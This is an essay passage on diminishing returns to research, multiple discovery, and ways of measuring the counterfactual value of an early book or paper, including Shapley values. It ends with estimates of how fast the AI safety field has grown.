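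*Leading the Herd Astray* describes another experiment with an online music market, in which researchers created false popularity by inverting the songs' true popularity. Among 12,207 participants, most songs' false popularity became real over time. A lead not based on merit could therefore sustain itself, at least for a while.

Success can also change how much people achieve. Restivo and van de Rijt (2012), in *Experimental Study of Informal Rewards in Peer Production*, gave awards to randomly chosen contributors from the most productive 1% on Wikipedia. Compared with similar contributors who got nothing, the winners became 60% more productive and were six times as likely to receive further awards from other people. Their extra work may explain some of those awards, but probably not the whole sixfold increase.

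Similarly, a first paper that became famous by luck can still do some good if the attention encourages its author to continue or persuades readers to join the field. How much of that good would have happened anyway depends on whether the next paper, had it come first, would have encouraged its own author and attracted the same readers.

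## Do researchers achieve less as their fields grow?

To measure diminishing returns without relying on citations, economists have mostly compared the results people want from research, such as new drugs, denser computer chips and larger harvests, with the money or number of researchers it took to get them.

### Steady progress from growing effort

If returns are logarithmic and a field's total work grows exponentially, the field should progress at a steady pace. Cotton-Barratt informally checked existing records for this pattern and asked readers to send him cases where the rule ought to fail.

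Drug research fits the pattern, since American regulators have approved new drugs at a roughly constant rate while spending on research has grown exponentially. A 2012 paper by Jack Scannell and colleagues, summarised in Scientific American's *Is Science Hitting a Wall?, Part 2*, found that the number of new drugs per billion dollars of research spending had halved about every nine years since 1950. That is a roughly hundredfold fall over sixty years, the figure that the OECD's *Artificial Intelligence in Science* reports from the same paper.

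But chemists may not be running out of easy drugs. Scannell and colleagues also blamed regulators, who now demand more evidence, and the good drugs already on the market, which any new drug has to beat. Competition from existing drugs is a kind of diminishing return, because earlier successes make the next drug less valuable. But stricter rules would raise the cost of a drug even if chemists had as many promising candidates as in 1950, so their effect is not a diminishing return. The decline also stopped around 2010. According to the OECD, approvals per dollar have risen modestly since, though each new drug now suits fewer patients.

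Cotton-Barratt's next example was the experience curve. When manufacturers double their output of a product, its cost tends to fall by a fixed percentage. If that percentage is 20, going from 1,000 units to 2,000 cuts the cost by 20%, and so does going from a million to two million. This matches logarithmic returns if the effort put into learning is proportional to output and each breakthrough cuts the cost by a percentage instead of a fixed sum. Both assumptions are plausible, but larger factories also lower costs without any learning.

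For science itself, Cotton-Barratt relied on the philosopher Nicholas Rescher, who argued in *Scientific Progress* (1978) that first-rate discoveries arrive at a steady rate while resources grow exponentially. Cotton-Barratt had derived the logarithmic rule before he came across Rescher's work, so the agreement is stronger evidence than if he had built the rule to fit. The weak point is the list of discoveries, because a historian who picks out the first-rate discoveries of each decade may choose about the same number every time, regardless of how much progress scientists made.

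Another problem with all three examples is that steady progress alongside growing effort doesn't show what the extra effort achieved. On a fully serial problem, progress stays steady however many researchers join, so the record will look like logarithmic returns even though the additional researchers add nothing.

### Computer chips and corn

The best-known measurements are in Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, which covers several industries, crops and firms as well as the whole US economy. Bloom and his co-authors define research productivity as

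research productivity = growth rate of output / effective number of researchers

The effective number of researchers is research spending divided by the wage of a highly skilled worker, so a team of well-paid experts counts as more researchers than an equally large team of beginners.

The number of transistors that fit on a computer chip has doubled about every two years since the early 1970s, a trend known as Moore's law. Keeping up that pace now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did then, so research productivity, measured as the growth rate divided by the number of researchers, has fallen to less than an eighteenth of its earlier level.

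The table compares chips with corn and with American agriculture as a whole. For corn, output is the yield per acre. The table uses a cautious version of the estimates, in which research effort grows one percentage point a year more slowly than in the main version.

| Case | Period | Yearly fall in research productivity | Fall for each doubling of output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer chips | 1971–2014 | 5.8% | about 12% |
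| US agriculture | 1970–2007 | 2.7% | about 67% |
| Corn, narrow count of research | 1969–2009 | 8.9% | about 99% |
| Corn, wider count of research | 1969–2009 | 5.2% | about 93% |

Returns to research diminished at fairly similar rates per year in chips and corn, but at very different rates per unit of progress. Chip density doubled more than twenty times in the period, and each doubling required only slightly more research than the last. Corn yields less than doubled, yet the research needed for each further percentage point grew enormously. These two cases therefore don't provide a typical rate of diminishing returns to apply to another field.

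The blog Nintil objects that Intel dominates the result for chips, and that some of the firms in the data may have got worse at research. Moore's law was also partly a plan. Chip makers agreed on targets for future chips and hired the people they needed to meet them. The data therefore show how much research it took to keep up the pace, but not how much slower progress would have been with one fewer researcher.

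### What counts as constant progress?

Bloom defines research productivity as constant if the same number of researchers always produces the same *percentage* growth. In a short comment, Equitable Growth's *Should-Read* asked, "why should that be the benchmark?"

Whether chip researchers became more or less productive depends on how we measure their output. Doubling every two years from 1971 to 2014 multiplies the number of transistors on a chip by about three million. The average researcher's productivity fell eighteenfold over that period if we measure percentage growth, but rose about 160,000-fold if we count transistors added. Percentage growth is the better measure if every doubling benefits people equally, and the transistor count is better if every added transistor does.

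Even the percentage standard may overstate the value of later contributions, because researchers can remain equally productive by that standard while doing less good. Suppose safety research halves the risk of a catastrophe from 20% to 10%, and then, with the same effort, halves it again to 5%. Research productivity in Bloom's sense has not changed, but the first halving removed 10 percentage points of risk and the second only 5.

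A fall in research productivity is also the net result of two opposite trends. According to *Where I have landed on “ideas getting harder to find”*, ideas get harder to find while people get better at finding them, and the rate of growth depends on the balance. Later researchers have better instruments and more knowledge. If their productivity still falls, and nothing else has changed, the remaining problems must have become harder by more than the recorded decline.

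### Newer estimates from patents and factories

*Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas* (Fort, Goldschlag and colleagues, 2026) disputes the claim that ideas are getting harder to find. It followed the patents of all US firms for 45 years. Average patents per unit of research input rose over that time, and the percentage increase in patents associated with a 1% increase in research input was flat or rising.

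Fort and colleagues then compared patents with growth. Firms whose patenting grew faster still had faster growth in output per worker, and this relationship was fairly steady. The growth that patents did not explain declined. On this reading, something other than research has slowed the economy down. Asterisk similarly argues that ideas may have become harder to sell rather than harder to find.

The amount of knowledge in a patent can change, however. If firms now split one invention among three patents, or apply for patents on things they would once have ignored, patents per dollar can rise while ideas per dollar fall. The steady link between patents and growth is some reassurance, but firms growing for other reasons may also apply for more patents.

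A study of US manufacturers from 1976 to 2018 looked at how efficiently firms produce rather than at their patents (abstract in Marginal Revolution, *The Rising Returns to R&D*, 2025). It found that the marginal returns to research had risen sharply and that new techniques were becoming obsolete faster. So a firm may gain more from a new technique than it used to, but for a shorter time, because its rivals soon have something better.

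This would explain how firms could gain more from research while the economy did not. It also matters for counterfactual value, because a technique that a rival would have overtaken within a year puts the world at most a year ahead, however much profit it earns in that time.

These studies use different measures, so they don't refute Bloom's result. But they make it harder to infer from slow growth and rising research budgets that researchers are running out of good problems.

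### Three causes that look alike

Suppose a field of ten researchers produces ten results a year. Later it has a hundred researchers and produces fifty. Output per person has halved, and there are at least three possible reasons.

The easier problems may be gone, so each remaining one takes twice as long. Researchers may be duplicating effort, so they solve a hundred problems a year but half their solutions repeat somebody else's. Or the later entrants may be less able or less motivated, in which case the original ten could each still produce one result a year while the other ninety average about 0.44.

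The three causes have different consequences for a newcomer. If the easy problems are gone, even a brilliant newcomer will achieve less than she would have at the start. If researchers are duplicating each other's work, she can avoid this by choosing a question nobody else is working on, and duplication would fall if the field shrank or its members coordinated better. If later entrants are weaker on average, a newcomer as good as the founders will achieve as much as they did. Only the first cause supports the claim that early work is more productive.

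Bloom's wage adjustment deals with part of the third cause, because a less able researcher usually earns less and so counts for less. It does nothing about duplication. Nor does it account for motivation, which may differ a great deal between someone who joins an obscure field out of conviction and someone who joins a popular one for a secure career. (The difference can also go the other way, if an obscure field attracts cranks and a popular one can choose among hundreds of applicants.)

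A shortage of equipment can also lower output per researcher as a field grows. Growiec, McAdam and Mućk used US patent applications from 1968 to 2019 to estimate how research labour and research capital combine. They found that neither can easily replace the other, since a 1% change in their relative cost shifts the ratio between them by only 0.7% to 0.8%. The productivity of research labour rose by about 1% a year. They concluded that research is short of capital rather than ideas. In a field whose experiments need expensive computing, hiring people faster than buying computers would lower output per person, but more money could reverse the decline.

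### Papers per author in young fields

Chips and corn had been the subject of research for decades before Bloom's data begin. Bettencourt, Kaiser and colleagues (2008), in *Population modeling of the emergence and development of scientific fields*, followed six fields from near their beginnings. For each year they compared the number of new papers with the number of new authors, meaning people who had just entered the field, and fitted the relation

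new papers = C × (new authors)^α

where C is a constant. If the exponent α is 1, doubling the number of new authors doubles the number of papers. Above 1, papers more than double, so papers per new author increase as the field grows. Below 1, they decrease. The last column below applies the exponent to a tenfold increase in new authors.

| Field | α | Change in papers per new author |
|---|---|---|
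| Quantum computing, once large | 1.37 | +134% |
| Carbon nanotubes | 1.32 | +109% |
| Cosmological inflation | 1.28 | +91% |
| Cosmic strings | 1.13 | +35% |
| Quantum computing, while small | 1.00 | none |
| H5N1 influenza | 0.87 | −26% |
| Prions and scrapie | 0.78 | −40% |

Four of the six fields had increasing returns, at least in their later years. Quantum computing switched from constant to increasing returns around 1994 and 1995, when researchers found new algorithms and ran the first experiments. By then, about a thousand new authors were joining each year. This is the best evidence here that a field can have a long period of preparation before additional people become more productive.

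However, Bettencourt and colleagues counted papers regardless of their importance. A hundred papers that each add a small detail raise α as much as a hundred discoveries. They also suspected that the high values for nanotubes and quantum computing partly reflect generous funding and media attention.

Counting papers per *new* author can also mislead, because people who joined in earlier years keep publishing but are no longer counted. If a field gains 100 new authors in its first year and 200 in its tenth, the tenth year's papers may come from a thousand active researchers. Papers per new author would then rise even if nobody had become more productive.

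*Allometric Scaling in Scientific Fields* (Dong, Li and colleagues, 2017) avoided this by comparing the total number of papers with the total number of distinct authors in each of 851 subfields of physics, 767 of mathematics and 129 of economics. The number of papers scaled as the number of authors to the power of 1.04 in physics, 1.07 in mathematics and 1.01 in economics, so a subfield with ten times as many authors had between 2% and 19% more papers per author.

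Even this small advantage depended on how they counted authors. When they counted each author once for every paper they appeared on, the exponents fell to 0.88, 0.96 and 0.95. A tenfold larger subfield then had 8% to 25% fewer papers per author appearance, because its papers had more co-authors. Particle-collider experiments, which average nearly 18 authors per paper, lowered the physics exponent. Excluding papers with more than ten authors raised it to 0.98.

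Dong and colleagues compared large subfields with small ones rather than following one field as it grew. Large subfields may be large because they have more good problems to work on. If researchers move to where the good problems are, output per author could be similar across subfields even if each one has steeply diminishing returns.

### When people arrive or leave suddenly

To get around this, economists look for events that change the number of researchers for reasons unrelated to the supply of good problems. *The Collapse of the Soviet Union and the Productivity of American Mathematicians* (2012), by George Borjas and Kirk Doran, studies one such event. Before the collapse, Soviet mathematicians worked largely apart from Western ones and were strong in different subjects. Afterwards, more than a thousand emigrated, and about a third settled in the United States.

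Borjas and Doran compared American mathematicians whose subjects overlapped heavily with Soviet strengths to those whose subjects did not. After 1992, the first group became less productive relative to the second. Mathematicians in the first group were also less likely to write an exceptionally successful paper and more likely to move to a lower-ranked university or stop publishing. The work of Soviet émigrés roughly made up for the Americans' lost output, but Borjas and Doran found no evidence that the émigrés greatly increased the total.

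The study followed the same Americans before and after the Soviet mathematicians arrived, so weaker later entrants can't explain the decline. The remaining explanations are used-up problems, duplication, and competition for a limited number of university jobs and limited journal space. If a Soviet mathematician got the only post in a department, an American had to go elsewhere, even if there were enough good problems for both. This competition is the most serious objection to treating the episode as evidence of diminishing returns. The episode is still strong evidence of displacement, because many people joined and output hardly rose.

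In *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?*, Pierre Azoulay, Christian Fons-Rosen and Joshua Graff Zivin (2019) compared the small subfields of 452 eminent life scientists who died while still active with similar subfields whose eminent scientists lived on. After a scientist's death, their collaborators published less in the subfield, while people who had never worked with them published about 8.6% more. These additional papers were disproportionately likely to become highly cited.

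The newcomers drew on different earlier literature than the star's circle did. If the subfield had run out of good problems, the star's death would not have created new ones. Azoulay and his co-authors concluded that outsiders had been reluctant to challenge the leading figure. Later entrants can therefore be less productive because of the people already in charge, and a founder who does excellent work may also delay good work by others.

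The design is convincing because the timing of a death is largely accidental. But it measures the effect of a change in leadership, not of a change in the field's size. The results are also averages over medical and biological subfields in which a star scientist could influence grants and publication. In a field without such a dominant figure, there may be few outsiders waiting to enter.

### Do large fields slow down?

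For *Slowed canonical progress in large fields of science*, Johan Chu and James Evans (2021) studied 1.8 billion citations among 90 million papers in 241 subjects. In years when a field published many papers, a larger share of its citations went to papers that were already famous, the list of most-cited papers changed less from year to year, and new papers were less likely to become classics.

Their explanation is that readers and reviewers have limited attention. When a field publishes a few hundred papers a year, its members can read and discuss the promising ones, but when it publishes tens of thousands, they rely on the works everybody knows, and a good new idea may never be properly considered. This differs from the three causes above because the later researchers may be solving problems as good as the early ones, but their solutions go unused.

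Preferential attachment, the tendency of well-cited papers to attract more citations, could produce much of the same pattern even if progress hadn't slowed. A field's annual output usually increases with its age, and older papers have had longer to build up a lead. Chu and Evans's comparisons of fields of different sizes help separate the effects of size and age, but a stable list of famous papers is still only indirect evidence of how much researchers are discovering. Physicists could keep making important discoveries while citing the same ten classics for decades.

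Michael Park, Erin Leahey and Russell Funk (2023) tried to measure something closer to novelty in *Papers and patents are becoming less disruptive over time*. They used an index that depends on whether later authors who cite a paper also cite its references:

disruptiveness = (a − b) / (a + b + c)

Here a is the number of later papers that cite the paper but none of its references, b is the number that cite both, and c is the number that cite only the references. If a is 10, b is 5 and c is 5, the score is 0.25. The idea is that people stop citing the earlier literature once a disruptive paper makes it unnecessary.

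Across 45 million papers, the average disruptiveness score fell between 1945 and 2010 by 92% in the social sciences and by nearly 100% in the physical sciences. Scores for patents fell similarly. However, the number of highly disruptive papers per year stayed about the same while the total number of papers grew enormously. As with new drugs, more effort produced about the same number of important results.

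*Dataset Artefacts are the Hidden Drivers of the Declining Disruptiveness in Science* (Holst et al., 2024) argues that the fall comes largely from faulty records. If a database lists no references for a paper, no later paper can appear to cite those references, so b and c are zero and the paper gets the maximum score of 1 as soon as anyone cites it. Such records were more common for older papers, most of which did have references.

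A few records with no references are enough to distort an average. Suppose ordinary papers always score 0.02 and records with no references score 1. If such records make up 20% of the total in 1945 and 2% in 2010, the average falls from about 0.22 to 0.04, a drop of over 80%, even though ordinary papers score the same as before. Park and his co-authors replied in 2025 that a significant decline remains when these records are left out. Reference lists have also become longer over the decades, which makes later papers more likely to cite one of a paper's references and so lowers its score. The original figures of more than 90% therefore can't be used to judge how much less novel research has become. Chu and Evans used the same kind of index for one of their results, so that result has the same weakness.

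### How well do these cases represent a small field?

None of these records begins with the first few researchers. The data on chips start in 1971, when the industry already employed many engineers, and mathematics was thousands of years old when the Soviet mathematicians arrived. A rule that holds between 10,000 and 20,000 researcher-years may not hold between 10 and 20. Wagner-Döbler's square-root pattern for young sciences suggests a slower decline, but Cotton-Barratt was unsure how well its measure, the number of first-rate contributors, represents progress.

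Quantum computing before the mid-1990s is the nearest match in size to a field with a few hundred people, and its papers per new author neither rose nor fell. The nearest match in purpose may be research on H5N1 influenza, which grew because people feared a pandemic. In that field, a tenfold increase in new authors came with 26% fewer papers per new author. If returns are logarithmic, a tenfold increase in total work lowers the value of the next unit of work by 90%. The two figures could both be right if the later papers were much less valuable than the early ones, but nobody has measured whether they were.

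Duplication probably depends on size more than the other causes do. Two hundred people who attend the same workshops can find out who is working on what, which is impossible in a field of fifty thousand. A small field may therefore waste less effort, unless its members keep their work secret or all pursue the same fashionable idea. Competition for jobs may or may not be a problem in a small field. American mathematics departments had few vacancies in 1992, but a young field whose funders are looking for people to hire can take in newcomers without pushing anyone out. If its budget is fixed, newcomers may push others out, as they did in mathematics, though on a smaller scale.

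Progress is also easier to measure in industries than in many research fields. An engineer can count transistors and a farmer can weigh corn, so each knows when progress slows. AI safety has no agreed measure of progress for work on systems that don't exist yet. A researcher could count its papers and authors, as Bettencourt and colleagues did, but the resulting exponent could be above 1 even if the field made no progress on its main problem.

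## How can the counterfactual effect of one book or paper be measured?

Even a good measure of progress in AI safety would not show how much of that progress depended on a particular book. Nobody can observe what would have happened without the book, so researchers have to infer it from what other people were doing at the time.

### Missing failures and unreliable memories

Historians mostly study books that succeeded. Suppose fifty people each write the first book on a different obscure danger. Two of the books start fields worth 500 points each, and nobody reads the other forty-eight. The average first book is then worth 20 points at most, but someone who studied only the two famous ones would estimate the average at 500.

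The record is also missing people who would have done the same work. A researcher who sees a rival publish her result may drop the project and never mention it, which makes the rival look irreplaceable. Hill and Stein (2025) could identify some of these dropped projects in *Scooped! Estimating Rewards for Priority in Science* because structural biologists deposit their results in a database before publication. Of the projects that a rival beat to publication, about 15% were never published. Projects that researchers drop earlier are even harder to find.

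Asking people what influenced them is of limited help in measuring a book's counterfactual effect. A researcher who says a book brought her into a field may correctly recall reading it and joining soon afterwards, but she can't observe what she would have done without it. A lecture or a friend might have brought her in a year later. She may also remember a widely cited book more clearly than the blog post that led her to it.

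Scientists can misjudge even their current rivals. Hill and Stein asked 822 structural biologists how likely they were to be scooped, meaning that a competitor publishes the same result first, between submitting a paper and publishing it. The average answer was 27%, while the true figure was about 3%. (Only 9% of the people they contacted replied, and the most worried may have been the most likely to answer.) So an author's later claim that somebody else was or wasn't about to publish is weak evidence. Expert ratings of many works would average out some of these errors, but not those the experts share.

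Citations can similarly mislead a historian into thinking that a later team relied on an earlier one. A third of the scooped papers in Hill and Stein's data cite the winning paper, although the two teams had finished their work independently. When the papers came out more than eight months apart, the share was 64%.

### How much is a two-year lead worth?

Lead time, or how much sooner a result arrived because of a contribution, is easier to estimate than counterfactual value as a whole. A historian can use drafts, letters and laboratory records to find out who else was working on the result and estimate when they would have finished. How much harm each year of delay would have done is a separate question.

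Suppose a book starts a field in 2020, and the field then does 10 points of good a year until 2070, or 500 points in total. If somebody else would have started the field with a similar book in 2022, the first book's counterfactual value is 20 points. If nobody else would ever have started it, the value is 500 points. The book could have the same text, readers and citations in both cases, but it is worth 25 times as much in the second.

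Usually we don't know which case we are in. Suppose there is a 90% chance that a similar book would have appeared two years later, and a 10% chance that none ever would. The expected value is then

0.9 × 20 + 0.1 × 500 = 68 points

Nearly three-quarters of this comes from the 10% chance. An estimate based only on the most likely lead time, two years, would undervalue the book by a factor of more than three.

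The value of a lead also depends on how the field develops. If the yearly benefit rises steadily from nothing in 2020 to 20 points in 2070, the total is still 500. A field that starts two years late and follows the same path misses the last two years of that path, when the yearly benefit is highest, so the lead is worth 39 points instead of 20. The lead is worth less if displacement lets the late field catch up.

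### Merton and multiple discovery

Isaac Newton and Gottfried Leibniz independently invented calculus, and Charles Darwin and Alfred Wallace independently arrived at evolution by natural selection. The sociologist Robert Merton thought such *multiple discoveries* were the normal case. In *Singletons and multiples in scientific discovery*, Merton (1961) argued that it is discoveries made only once that need a special explanation. He claimed that "all scientific discoveries are in principle multiples" (quoted in *Classics in Historiography of Science*).

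Henry Cavendish's case comes close to showing what happens without a scientist's contribution. Many of his discoveries were still unknown when he died, and other scientists made them independently. If all science were like this, a discoverer would only make discoveries happen sooner, though it could be much sooner.

Merton's evidence was weaker than his claim. Lists of multiple discoveries already existed, including one of 148 cases that Ogburn and Thomas published in 1922. According to INSEAD Knowledge, critics attacked that list for being imprecise about what counts as the same idea. In *How common is independent discovery?*, Matt Clancy, who writes about research on innovation, makes the more basic objection that such lists show that multiple discovery is possible but not how common it is, because they aren't drawn from a representative sample of ideas.

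*Some Comments on Multiple Discovery in Mathematics* (2014) quotes a passage in which Merton himself called the hypothesis "apparently incorrigible". It is hard to refute because multiple discoveries count in its favour, and when only one person made a discovery, a supporter can always reply that others would have made it had they not read about it first.

*Is Science Inevitable?* (2025) tests whether breakthroughs are usually made independently more than once, using Merton's 264 cases and three larger collections, and concludes that they are. In its citation data, it counts papers as a multiple discovery if they independently displace the same earlier paper. But papers can do that without sharing an idea, just as cars and trams both displaced horse-drawn carriages.

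The test also relies on the disruption index, which is based on whether later papers cite a work without citing its references. According to *Uncovering simultaneous breakthroughs with a robust measure of disruptiveness* (2025), this index can completely hide a simultaneous discovery. Suppose two teams make the same discovery, the second team's paper cites the first team's, and a hundred later papers cite both. Because all hundred cite the second paper along with one of its references, the second paper gets the lowest possible score, −1, as if it had only added a detail to earlier work.

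Merton's later statement of his thesis is more useful for judging a young field. In *Resistance to the Systematic Study of Multiple Discoveries in Science*, Merton (1963) wrote that discoveries become "virtually inevitable" once the necessary knowledge and tools exist and enough investigators are paying attention to the problem. A neglected field lacks that attention, so even if Merton was right about established science, his argument gives little reason to think that somebody else would soon have written the first serious book on a danger that hardly anyone had noticed.

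### Teams that lost the race

Hill and Stein's study of structural biology gives examples of replaceable work. Structural biologists work out the three-dimensional shapes of proteins and similar molecules, and journals require them to deposit each structure in the Protein Data Bank, which keeps it secret until publication. Hill and Stein looked for cases where one team had already deposited its structure when another team released the same or a very similar one. They found 1,611 such races between 1999 and 2017, involving about 5% of all projects.

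In one race, teams from the University of California, Irvine and Leiden University deposited nearly identical structures a week apart in 2013. Irvine's became public in June and appeared in *Science*, and Leiden's became public in August and appeared in a less prominent journal. After five years, the Irvine paper had 52 citations and the Leiden paper 39. Without the Irvine team, biologists would have had essentially the same structure about two months later.

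Losing a race reduced a paper's citations by 21% on average, which left the loser with 44% of the pair's total. The winners' structures were hardly more precise than the losers'. Winning was not completely random, since teams from the top fifty universities made up 28% of the winners and 22% of the losers, but Hill and Stein adjusted for differences like this. Much of a winner's advantage in citations was therefore a reward for being a few months ahead, and was almost no evidence of what the world would have lacked without the winner's paper.

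The winner's share of citations also depended on reputation. A well-known laboratory received 65% of the pair's citations when it beat an obscure one, but an obscure laboratory that beat a well-known one received only 46%.

### Would anyone have done it later?

Most projects had no rival so close behind, but someone else might still have started the same work later. Edge's *Kaleidoscopic Discovery Engine* states the common view that another person would often have made the same discovery within a few months or years. Clancy's rough estimate is much longer. He noted that scientists face about a 2% to 3% chance of being scooped on a project, and supposed that the same chance applied every year after a researcher gave up. The table adds the median waiting times this implies.

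| Chance per year that someone else publishes the idea | Chance that nobody has after 20 years | Median wait |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 67% | 34 years |
| 3% | 54% | 23 years |
| 10% | 12% | 7 years |

The result depends heavily on how long the risk of being scooped lasts. Clancy assumed a year, and calculated that a two-year project would make rediscovery even less likely. But Hill and Stein counted only rivals who published between a team's deposit and its release, which are usually two to six months apart. If we take four months as typical, a 3% risk corresponds to about 9% a year. The chance that nobody publishes the structure within twenty years is then 16%, and the median wait is under eight years. For structural biology, the bottom row of the table is probably more accurate than the upper two.

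Clancy suggested 10% a year for ideas that researchers expect to be important, since these attract more people. In one analysis, the most popular group of proteins had almost fifty times as many submissions as the median group. He thought the least replaceable ideas were important ones that few people had expected to matter. If hardly anyone is working on such an idea and its discoverer gives up, the next person may not come along for decades.

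Wars offer another kind of evidence, because they separate scientists who would normally read each other's work. Clancy describes a study by Iaria, Schwarz and Waldinger, which found that the titles of papers from the two sides of the First World War became less alike each year until the war ended. The Cold War kept Soviet and American mathematicians apart for much longer. The American mathematician Persi Diaconis said in 1990 that a problem had stumped him for twenty years and nobody he asked in America could help. Soviet researchers, he said, had done a lot of work on such problems.

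These cases show that a large community of able people can go without an idea for a long time, but not how often this happens. The First World War also gave scientists on each side new problems to work on, so their research might have diverged even if the journals had arrived on time.

### Idea twins

In *Idea Twins*, Bikard, who teaches strategy at the business school INSEAD, describes his automatic method for identifying simultaneous discoveries. It picks out pairs of papers that later authors often cite together in the same brackets, as if crediting both for one idea. He found 10,927 pairs in PubMed, a database of biomedical papers. The papers in a pair tend to have similar wording and to be published around the same time, often back to back in the same journal issue.

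When two papers really do contain the same idea, we know that the earlier one had a replacement and roughly how soon it came. If only one of them becomes famous, the idea can't explain the difference, so researchers can look for the effect of the journal, the authors' reputations or a few weeks' lead, which is rarely possible otherwise.

But we can't use the pairs to estimate what share of discoveries have a twin, because a paper with no twin in the data may still have had a rival. The method finds a pair only if both papers have at least five citations and the full text of at least three later papers that cite them together is available. Hill and Stein add that it misses cases in which one team received nearly all the citations or a competing team abandoned its project.

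### Why a book may be harder to replace

A protein has one correct structure, so two competent teams will produce nearly the same result. Hill and Stein contrast this with economics, where several teams may study how a minimum wage affects employment but use different methods and places, so the first to publish doesn't necessarily scoop the rest. Someone writing a book about a future danger, or a research agenda for dealing with it, has even more choices.

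Suppose a book makes ten important points, and each has an independent 80% chance of appearing elsewhere within five years. The chance that all ten will have appeared by then is only 11%, and somebody would still have to combine them in a form people want to read. The book's persuasiveness may be harder to replace than any of its points. Edge quotes the physician William Osler as saying that credit in science goes to whoever convinces the world, not to whoever has the idea first.

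But readers may not need all ten points. If a different book with only five of them would have persuaded the same people, the original was replaceable for that purpose. Whether a book is replaceable depends on how similar the replacement must be, since most books could be replaced if any warning about the same danger counts, but none could if only the same text does.

Economists have disputed how replaceable John Maynard Keynes's *General Theory of Employment, Interest and Money* (1936) was. Don Patinkin compared the book's "central message" with that of earlier work and concluded that neither the Polish economist Michał Kalecki nor the Swedish economists of the Stockholm School had anticipated it. *Keynes's German Contenders 1932-1944* objects that this test neglects the sociology of knowledge. A historian who looked instead for particular ideas that several economists shared could find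 Keynes much easier to replace.

The claim about early contributions concerns their effect on later work. For example, we would want to know whether, without Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014), another book or event would have brought a similar number of able people into AI safety, and when. It doesn't matter whether anyone else would have written the same chapters.

### Sharing the credit

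When several people contribute to a result, their counterfactual values may not add up to its total value. Suppose two books are published and the result is worth 100 points. If either book would have been enough, removing one changes nothing, so each has a counterfactual value of 0. If both were needed, removing either one loses all 100 points, so each has a counterfactual value of 100.

The *Shapley value*, named after the mathematician Lloyd Shapley, instead divides the total among the contributors. To calculate each person's share, we imagine the contributors arriving in every possible order and average the amount that person adds on arrival. If either book is enough, the first author to arrive adds 100 and the second adds 0. If both are needed, the first adds 0 and the second adds 100. Each author's average is 50 in both cases.

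| | Counterfactual value of each author | Sum of counterfactual values | Shapley value of each author |
|---|---|---|---|
| Either book is enough | 0 | 0 | 50 |
| Both books are needed | 100 | 200 | 50 |

Double counting like that in the second row is easy to do in the history of a field. If a book recruits a researcher who then does work worth 100 points, the work might have needed both the book and the researcher. A historian who credits the author and the researcher with 100 points each, then adds up the credit, counts 200 points for work worth 100.

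Sempere (2019) argued in *Shapley values* that people who want to do good should maximise their Shapley value instead of their counterfactual value. In one of his examples, twenty people can either join a project worth 100 points that needs all of them, or each work alone on something worth 10. Each person in the joint project has a counterfactual value of 100, so people maximising counterfactual value would all join, even though they would achieve 200 points in total by working alone. Each person's Shapley value from joining is only 5, so people maximising Shapley value would work alone.

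The method can also give a lot of credit to whoever creates an opportunity. If an employer offers a job worth 100 points and any of three otherwise idle applicants could do it, Sempere gives the employer 75 points and each applicant 8.33. By the same arithmetic, if any of three teams could solve a problem, the person who first posed it would get 75% of the credit.

But Shapley values can give bad advice when other people have already decided what to do. Philosophy Now retells two rescue missions that the philosopher Derek Parfit used to argue against dividing the total among the participants. In the first, a mission will save a hundred people whether or not you join. A one-fifth share would credit you with 20 lives, although your joining saves nobody and you would do more good where you can save someone. In the second, you and three others are all needed to save the hundred, but you could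 save fifty alone elsewhere. A quarter share is only 25, so you would go elsewhere and the hundred would die, even though the other three were ready to help.

A defender of the Shapley value can say that we should treat the other rescuers' choices as fixed. That gives the right answer, but it leaves you as the only person with a decision to make, and Sempere notes that the Shapley value equals the counterfactual value when there is only one agent. His example of the twenty people is different because all of them are still deciding. They could also choose between the two plans by comparing their total values, 100 and 200, without dividing credit.

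The Shapley value also depends on how we group the contributors. Sempere imagines a charity whose reminders lead 500,000 more people to get a government's vaccines. If the government counts as one contributor, the charity gets credit for 250,000 of those people. If the government counts as ten organisations, all of them necessary, the charity gets credit for about 45,000. A historian of AI safety would face the same problem when deciding whether to count a book's author, publisher and funder as one contributor or three.

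Shapley values are also designed to ignore the order in which people actually arrived, so that nobody can get more credit by waiting for others to go first. In the earlier example with a fixed deadline and a thousand other workers, everyone has a Shapley value of about 0.007, although the first worker's direct output was far larger than the last worker's. This might be a fair way to divide a prize, but it assumes that identical units of work deserve equal credit, so it can't show whether earlier work made more difference.

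An author deciding whether to write a book needs to know its counterfactual value, which depends on the chance that nobody else will write one. If a rival has a 60% chance of finishing an equally good book, and either book would be worth 100 points, her book has an expected counterfactual value of 40 points, ignoring any lead time. If the rival's book is already at the printer, hers adds almost nothing. But if each author gives up because she has heard of the other, neither book is written and all 100 points are lost.

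## What does the history of AI safety show?

A handful of people worked on AI safety in the early 2000s, and more than a thousand did by 2025. If the first contributions to a field are worth much more than later ones, the history of AI safety should show some sign of it. That history is well documented for such a young field, though even the field's size is hard to estimate.

### How fast the field has grown

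In 2022 about 400 people worked full-time on AI safety, 300 of them on technical research and 100 on policy and other non-technical work. By September 2025 there were about 1,100, including 600 in technical research. These figures are sums of the estimated staff at every AI safety organisation that could be found. Technical staff grew by about 21% a year between 2010 and 2025, doubling roughly every three and a half years.

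Critics pointed out that this count covers only people at AI safety organisations, so it leaves out everyone who does the same work under another name, such as a professor who calls it machine learning. It also missed many Chinese groups. Its figures for individual organisations are rough too. It listed 10 technical staff at Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI, but a researcher there put the number at 18. It listed 25 at Cambridge's Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, but someone who works there thought perhaps a quarter of them studied the risks of advanced AI.

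The fivefold rise in non-technical staff is especially doubtful. Nearly 300 of the 489 people on the 2025 list worked at organisations that already existed in 2022. Some of those organisations have hired since, but the earlier figure of 100 probably missed a lot of people.

Another way to measure the field is to count its papers. The three main machine-learning conferences (ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS) accepted 55,794 papers from 2019 onwards, and a language model classified 2,328 of them as AI safety based on their titles and abstracts. The 2026 figures exclude NeurIPS, which had not yet taken place.

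| Year | AI safety papers | Share of all accepted papers |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 9 | 0.3% |
| 2022 | 48 | 1.0% |
| 2023 | 101 | 1.5% |
| 2024 | 370 | 4.2% |
| 2025 | 744 | 6.1% |
| 2026 (partial) | 999 | 8.3% |

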